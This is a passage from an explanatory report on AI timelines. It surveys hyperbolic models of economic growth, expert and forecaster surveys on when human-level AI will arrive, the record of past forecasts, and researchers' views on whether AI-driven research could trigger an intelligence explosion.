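where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. In Kremer's simplest case B is 1, so each doubling takes half as long, as in Chalmers's example of AI designers who keep doubling their own speed. Solving the equation gives

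y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the current date and T is the date of divergence. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like this to world population. They announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Roodman's date of divergence

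David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more sophisticated version to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later history. He hoped the randomness would make divergence merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side.

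His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), puts B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Other selections of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson gives a finite version of the forecast, a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

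The confidence range does not allow for the equation being wrong, and other researchers have obtained quite different dates from similar curves.

| Fit | Data | Date of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population over about 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Hanson, 2000 revision | World product over two million years | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2000 | Population and economic output | 2052 ± 10 |
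| Roodman, 2020 | World product since 10,000 BC | 2047 ± 16 |

Hanson fitted his curve only for comparison with his growth modes, and its average error was 10%. Roodman's results closely match those of Johansen and Sornette (2000) in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because everyone in this field uses much the same few estimates of the distant past.

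Roodman also checked how well his model would have predicted each observation from earlier ones. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The last four observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low relative to the simulations. The world economy's most recent doubling took 19 years, compared with about 13 on the fitted curve. The curve summarises ten thousand years of growth well, but it doesn't capture the suddenness of the industrial revolution or the steadiness of recent growth.

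Roodman treats the infinite output in 2047 as a sign that his equation stops being accurate before then, much as the older laws of physics fail near the speed of light. He expects output to stay finite. The time new ideas take to spread, for example, is enough to prevent literal infinity. Growth may also use up something it depends on. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, an explosion in output exhausted them and output collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an upward explosion, but his date is not an AI timeline, because his data include nothing about AI.

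### Can the data distinguish steps from a curve?

All these fits depend on guesses about the ancient world. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Kremer and Roodman both used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman put the uncertainty at 100% in either direction for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1, and gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones. He filled gaps in the record of income per person before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although Europeans probably became richer after the Black Death.

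Kremer replied to this kind of worry that the errors are large relative to the estimates but tiny in absolute terms. An estimate of 0.005% annual growth may be wrong by a factor of two, but nobody thinks the true figure was 1%. This is a good defence of the claim that growth has accelerated over ten thousand years, but it doesn't help us choose between Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve, because they differ mainly in what happened between a few widely spaced and doubtful observations.

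The outside view doesn't settle the choice either. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hyperbolic curve and the sequence of exponential modes could both count as outside views.

### Falling fertility and steady growth

Kremer's feedback has already weakened. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because people in richer societies have fewer children. A larger economy no longer produces correspondingly more potential inventors.

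Kremer anticipated this in a fuller version of his model. Population can only grow so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and incomes rise, until they are high enough that fertility falls. For plausible parameter values, growth in that model eventually becomes steady, so his work is poor support for a coming singularity unless something replaces the people who would have been born.

Growth at the economic frontier has also been very steady. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that world growth over the last half-century has been far slower than the long-run trend. These are the best-measured data in the record, so they should carry a lot of weight.

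Roodman replied that economists have no simple explanation for this steadiness. Standard growth models produce a constant rate only because their designers assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. Population growth is the most natural candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. The steady period could therefore equally be a pause of a century or two or a lasting change that economists do not yet understand.

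Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, offers an explanation of both the long acceleration and the steady period, and asks whether AI could cause explosive growth by 2100. He defines explosive growth as world product rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. In his account, for most of the past 10,000 years a larger economy could support more workers, more capital and better technology, all of which made it larger still. Once fertility fell, extra output no longer led to extra workers. If AI could do people's work, society could again turn extra output into extra workers by building more computers.

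Roodman illustrates why this matters with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy can then add four units of each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Output is now 6 × 6 = 36. It has grown fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each time.

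The illustration assumes that a given investment always yields the same technological progress, but new ideas may become harder to find. Roodman found that explosive growth could still occur in his models under fairly strong diminishing returns, because the resources available for research also grow. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects that small changes in assumptions can reverse the results of models like Davidson's. If the returns to everything that society can accumulate are even slightly less than proportional, growth eventually settles down, but if they are slightly more than proportional, output accelerates toward infinity.

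This objection is strong against any model that predicts infinite output, but weaker against Davidson's threshold of 30%, which an economy might exceed for a decade or two before diminishing returns slowed it. Davidson also gave some weight to what he called an ignorance perspective. On this view, even if we distrust every detailed model, we know that growth has sped up greatly before and should allow some chance that it will again. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

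### Jumps in single technologies

The world economy is a very broad measure, and AI might advance abruptly even if its progress doesn't resemble the economy's growth. Another possible reference class is sudden jumps in single technologies, such as the increase in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. One way to compare these jumps is by how many years of progress at the earlier rate each one equaled.

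How many years of progress a leap represents depends on how we extend the earlier trend. Suppose a machine's performance rises from 1 to 2 over 20 years and then leaps to 16. The leap represents 60 years of progress if we expected performance to keep doubling every 20 years, but 280 years if we expected it to keep rising by one unit every 20 years.

Choosing which technologies to count is harder still. A list of famous inventions would be biased towards large jumps, much as Davidson's list of research achievements was biased towards success, so a fair count must also include technologies that progressed smoothly.

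Even a reliable frequency of sudden leaps would only partly answer the question about AI, because a technology can leap ahead once and then return to its old pace. The singularity hypothesis predicts a lasting increase in pace, which Hanson's changes of growth mode match more closely.

### How much credence the history can support

Hanson's record contains two changes of growth mode in about two million years. If every year has the same chance of a change, the probability of another by 2100 is less than 0.01%. But for nearly all of those years, at most a few million people were alive and almost nothing changed. Hanson suggested that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or that larger economies have more chances to discover one. If either is true, it makes more sense to count doublings of the economy than years.

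World product has doubled about 27 times over the three growth modes, and the mode has changed twice, or roughly once every 13 doublings. If the economy keeps doubling every 19 years, it will double about four more times by 2100. If each doubling is equally likely to bring a change, the probability of another change is about 25% by 2100 and 4% within the next ten years.

These figures are very uncertain because they rest on only two events. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate gives a probability of between 3% and 65% by 2100. The interval assumes that Hanson identified the modes correctly. Counting the industrial revolution as two changes would raise the estimate, while a sceptic might argue that the farming and industrial revolutions were unique and are no evidence about a third. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be calculating growth rates if farming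 and industry had never appeared.

Economic growth has not always been steady, which weakens the case for dismissing rapid acceleration on that basis. Anyone who gives it a one in a thousand chance this century needs a specific reason to think that the future will differ from the past, such as a physical limit or a permanent shortage of new ideas. Two past changes in the economy are also not enough to support a 90% credence, or a confident claim that acceleration will begin in the next few years. Justifying either would take evidence about AI.

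These percentages also don't translate directly into a credence in the singularity hypothesis. A new growth mode might come from some other technology, or from AI that replaces workers across the economy without speeding up its own development. AI might also improve itself very quickly with little effect on world product, as Davidson warned in his report on takeoff speeds. The economic record gives a starting point for believing that something could make growth much faster, but it doesn't measure how strongly AI research feeds back on itself.

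## Expert forecasts of dates and their track record

Economic history doesn't show how AI works, so forecasters also ask AI researchers and people with a good record of predicting other events when machines will match humans. The median dates vary widely, from 2028 to 2098, largely because the questions differ. Most groups whose short-range forecasts we can check expected slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to suspect that their long-range dates are too late.

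### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the best-known question, respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outperform people at every task. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." HLMI would therefore exist once machines could do everything, even if no firm had started using them.

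| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 results. The dates come from an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a thirteen-year fall since 2022 because it uses 2060 as the earlier date.

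The expected wait halved between 2022 and 2024. The questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so they can't explain the drop. The largest fall came in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, so many researchers had probably changed their minds. But AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues that year instead of two, and the new mix of respondents may account for some of the fall.

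For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at those venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The 2042 figure therefore predates any capabilities AI systems gained in 2025 or 2026.

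### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

Other respondents to the 2024 survey estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. Their 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years.

This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes the definition that an occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". If machines can do all of a nurse's tasks better and more cheaply than a nurse, it is hard to see what else they would need to do the job.

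*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. However, respondents had to say when occupations would become automatable, which doesn't require firms to automate anything.

AI Impacts gave people random subsets of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the group asked about occupations has given much later dates than the other group in every survey. Because people were assigned at random, a gap this large is very unlikely to come from differences between the groups, so it must come from the questions.

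One possible reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and their awkward parts. Before the question on all occupations, respondents also gave dates for individual jobs, such as surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. This could have made the remaining obstacles more vivid. According to Portfolio, the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large, and thinks the different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

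Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the chance that a milestone will arrive by certain years, and the other half for the years by which it will have a certain chance of arriving. Respondents who are given fixed years tend to give later forecasts. For example, someone asked about the next twenty years might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving, but when asked how long it will take to reach a 10% chance, the same person might say ten years.

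The 56-year gap between the two milestones is about three times the change in the HLMI date from 2016 to 2024. Quoting 2042 as what AI researchers believe therefore means choosing the answer to one of two questions that should have had similar answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Tom Adamczewski, combines them and recommends quoting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes the answers better than either median, but it still averages two views that are hard to reconcile, and we don't know which one respondents would give up if they noticed the conflict.

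### How many opinions become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves year by year, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The table shows the method with three invented respondents.

| Chance of HLMI by | 2035 | 2045 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 80% | 85% | 98% |
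| Ben | 20% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Chloe | 2% | 5% | 8% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 45% | 51% | 81% |

The average of the three people's probabilities reaches 50% in about 2049. Their individual medians are 2035, 2045 and 2100, which have a median of 2045 and a mean of 2060. All three summaries are legitimate, but they measure slightly different things, and they differ more when a few people expect AI to take centuries.

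In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 100 years, while the pooled curve took about 120 years to reach 50%. Part of the difference may arise because the pooled curve also includes respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

Averaging also mixes disagreement between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty. Anna thinks HLMI will probably arrive by 2045 and Chloe thinks it almost certainly won't, but the average of 45% makes it look as if everyone is unsure.

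### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys, which compare the views of computer scientists, economists and other experts with those of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting geopolitical events.

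*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the condition would be met, which implies roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%) of AGI by 2050. The experts' overall median must therefore be later than 2050.

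The condition about agreement also affects what the panel is predicting. Forecasters use questions like this when no objective test exists, but people easily misread the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, records one such case. The Institute had reported a 23% probability that a scenario of rapid AI progress would best match the world in 2030, but experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario. Someone could be certain of that share and also certain that those panellists will be wrong. The Institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the problem.

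Agreement that AGI has arrived may also come long after some people think it has. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general, but it shows that people can disagree about whether the same systems have already reached a milestone.

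Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines general AI by lists of tests. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The tests for weakly general AI include a school-leaver's maths exam, an old video game and a conversation in which the system must pass for a human. The harder question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

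| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does so before 2100 | 2047 |
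| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Most of these dates are consistent with one another because they refer to different milestones. A system might pass Metaculus's tests in 2032 and still be unable to run a legal case for six months, and a panel might take another decade to agree that a later system was AGI. None of the dates is for transformative AI, because none of the milestones concerns AI's effect on the world.

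Definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. HLMI includes physical work, such as plumbing and surgery, which the Institute's definition of AGI mostly leaves out. HLMI should therefore arrive later, but AI researchers expected it eight years before the Institute's experts expected AGI. The Institute's tougher comparison with top professionals and its need for agreement could explain some of this. The two groups may also disagree, and the AI researchers answered well over a year before the Institute's experts.

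### Who does not answer

The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of about 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published a summary titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter on it argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the invitation and would have given different answers.

AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about observable traits such as career stage or region. The comparison can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents differ in how much they care about the future of AI, because nobody knows the non-respondents' opinions.

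With so few responses, even a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents could matter. Suppose the 10% who responded give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and the other 90% would have given it 35%. The average for everyone would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 35% = 36.5%, and it would reach 50% considerably later than 2042. If the non-respondents were more optimistic about AI's abilities than the respondents, the date would be earlier.

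The survey team also thinks it probably under-sampled researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. These researchers see new systems first, and they seem to expect faster progress. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic and adults in the United States. 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

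Including company researchers in proportion to their numbers might not change the AI Impacts date much, because they are a small minority of everyone who publishes on AI. Whether their opinions deserve extra weight matters more. They know more about the newest systems and say they use them more effectively. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who own shares in one benefit when others share their optimism. The gap between staff and public doesn't show how much comes from knowledge and how much from selection or financial interest.

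### The record of past predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. No matter when people made their predictions, they most often said AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement through quick and frequent feedback, which nobody gets on the date of human-level AI.

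Armstrong and Sotala's comparison shows that expertise had not led people to agree, and that an expert's confidence should not reassure us much. Critics of expert surveys, such as Émile Torres in Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, have used research of this kind to argue that experts predict AI no better than the public does. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because many of the predictions concerned dates that were still in the future, so nobody could yet say whose were more accurate.

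The forecast waits of 24 and 18 years in the last two AI Impacts surveys also fall within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common. These forecasts could reflect the same habit of placing AI about twenty years away. However, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved later with each survey if researchers were always predicting the same wait.

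Forecasts about the next year or two can be tested more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, participants predicted the length of the longest task, by METR's measure, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a new Anthropic model to its results, and the record was already above all three median forecasts. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

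In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AGI and is on the Institute's panel, so some of the forecasts were his own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
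| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most other panellists' were even lower. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic.

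These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but the dozens of errors were not independent. Todd traces many of his own to one question in early 2025, which was whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate. He often forecast something halfway between, and the faster progress continued. Anyone who made the same judgement would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and task length together. If progress had slowed to the earlier rate, the same people might have looked too optimistic on all three.

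The errors also weren't all in one direction. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point. This matters for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because people who underestimated AI's capabilities were still right that it would change the economy little in the short run.

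### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, a guess of six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This is a better record than many people would expect, since predicting rapid progress helps company leaders raise money and recruit staff, which gives them reason to exaggerate.

AI company leaders also have an advantage in making short-range predictions. A chief executive who predicts what AI will do in six months may already have seen an unreleased model do most of it, and helps decide when the public will see it. This advantage is much smaller for predictions about the 2030s, but the reasons to exaggerate remain. Under Todd's rule, events take one to three times as long as leaders say. If the rule applied to a claim that AGI is three years away, AGI would arrive in three to nine years, but the rule is based on short-range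 claims, which give little support for applying it that far ahead.

People outside the AI companies who worry about the technology's dangers have also shifted to earlier dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many of them used to expect the most extreme risks in perhaps a decade and now expect them within the next few years. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has said that an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027. These people belong to a small community, read the same evidence and hear each other's arguments, so if ten of them change their minds in the same month, that is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

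### From missed benchmarks to a date for AGI

Forecasters who were years too slow on benchmarks may not be decades too slow on AGI, depending on what they think remains to be done. A forecaster might expect AGI in 24 years because she thinks AI will need six years to master the kind of problem that benchmarks contain, and another 18 to learn things that benchmarks barely measure, such as managing a project for months or learning a job from colleagues. If AI then masters the benchmarks in two years and her estimate for the rest stays at 18, her AGI forecast shortens by only four years.

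If the surprise has no bearing on the other 18 years, she should expect AGI 20 years after her original starting point. If it shows that she underestimated the pace of all AI research by a factor of three, she should expect it eight years after that point. The error on benchmarks is consistent with either answer, so a forecaster has to judge how far progress on benchmarks and progress on the remaining problems have the same causes. AI might also speed up research on those problems, and the published HLMI dates don't show how much speedup respondents allowed for.

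Todd also discusses a long-range forecast that may already have failed. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not finished checking the solution, and doing so could take several years, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

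If the solution holds up, researchers were wrong by about 28 years on a task much closer to original research than a benchmark is, which is stronger evidence against their long-range dates than any test score. But AI Impacts asked about many milestones, and a few would probably arrive very early even if the researchers' probabilities were reasonable. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check many proofs automatically and a system can practise on millions of problems without waiting for experiments. A forecaster could reasonably bring the date for automated mathematics forward by decades, but the date for machines that can do every task by much less.

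## Expert opinion on the speed of progress once AI does research

Surveys that ask AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive often also ask what would happen next. The typical respondent gives a very rapid takeoff a real chance but doesn't expect one. The median answers range from 10% to 80%, depending on what the question says has to happen and how soon.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

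Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than AI Impacts' later definition, which covers every task. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would exceed it within two years and within thirty years, to the point that it "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

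| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the medians as a low probability of a fast takeoff but a significant probability of superintelligence within thirty years. The thirty-year estimate depends heavily on who replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the largest group had attended a meeting on building AGI. Without that group, the overall median probability of superintelligence within thirty years would be between 50% and 60%. The most-cited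 authors gave it a 50% probability.

### Is the intelligence-explosion argument correct?

Thirty years may be long enough for superintelligence to arrive through ordinary research, so respondents could give a high probability in Müller and Bostrom's survey without believing in self-improvement. AI Impacts has asked about self-improvement directly. Some of its respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up progress in technology generally and in AI particularly. According to the argument, this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude ..." in less than five years. Respondents then judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

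The table compares the 2016 answers, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, with those of 299 respondents in 2023.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

AI Impacts reports the median answer as "about even", but researchers were divided. Fewer than a quarter chose that answer in either year, and about half put the chance at 40% or less. The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, since someone who thinks a tenfold speedup is possible but improbable might still call it broadly correct.

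AI Impacts asked other respondents one of two questions that assume HLMI will exist. One group estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make the worldwide pace of technological progress "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". The other estimated the chance that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

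| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatic speedup within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speedup within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These answers are fairly consistent. A 20% chance of a speedup within two years and an 80% chance within thirty imply roughly a 30% to 40% chance within five, depending on how one spreads the probability over the years in between. That is slightly below the median for the argument, and the word "could" may explain the difference. Respondents also thought a speedup more likely than vastly superhuman AI, which makes sense if a very large number of machines could transform technology without any being far cleverer than a person.

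Only one median changed between 2016 and 2023, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier. Researchers apparently changed their minds about how soon machines would match people but not about what would follow. Alternatively, people may tend to choose round numbers when asked about something so remote, and those answers would look stable whatever happened in AI.

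Professional AI forecasters can expect much faster progress than researchers do. Lifland's 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder is three times the median researcher's figure for two years after HLMI, even though the Automated Coder is a much less demanding milestone. The difference may be partly because AI Impacts' question covers all professions, including physical ones.

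### Researchers' reasons

Interviews can show why someone expects or doubts an intelligence explosion, which a percentage can't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the others came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry. The interviewers asked how AI would change the pace of AI research, whether this effect might feed back on itself, and whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea.

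Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described a similar route to it, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles research tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

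Fifteen also distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

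Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a company scientist who expected self-improvement to be gradual and easy to observe.

We can infer little from this split about which side is right, because both sides have reasons for their views besides the evidence. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Interviewees also mentioned the financial motives and self-selection that complicate the survey of Anthropic's staff. Academics who raise the subject risk looking like cranks.

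The interviews can't show how common each view is either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom they found seven through papers on related topics and ten through personal contacts or recommendations. Their definition of an intelligence explosion is also confusing. In it, each generation of AI builds the next "faster and better than the last time", which suggests hyperbolic growth, but the result is only "exponential growth". Two researchers could accept that definition and still expect very different speeds.

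Field and colleagues describe two smaller interview studies. David Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI in 2024 about the kinds of work AI research involves and when AI would be able to do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI had fully automated AI research, then discussed with them what would hold progress back and where AI labour would speed it up. Five people are too few to represent a profession, but unlike in most surveys, disagreements about when automation will happen don't affect the answers about speed, because everyone assumes it has already happened.

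According to Playtech, 26% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. Fewer said that AGI already existed. The poll described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Respondents may have been thinking of AI that writes code for its successors, which doesn't by itself make progress accelerate.

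Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes senior researchers from universities and AI companies, argue that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparing for one is urgent. But researchers who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the number of authors is weak evidence of how common this view is in the field.

### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked participants for the probability of a precisely defined speedup. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people METR called experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

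The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to achieve the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements made to models after their initial training were the part of this growth most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical computing power probably would not.

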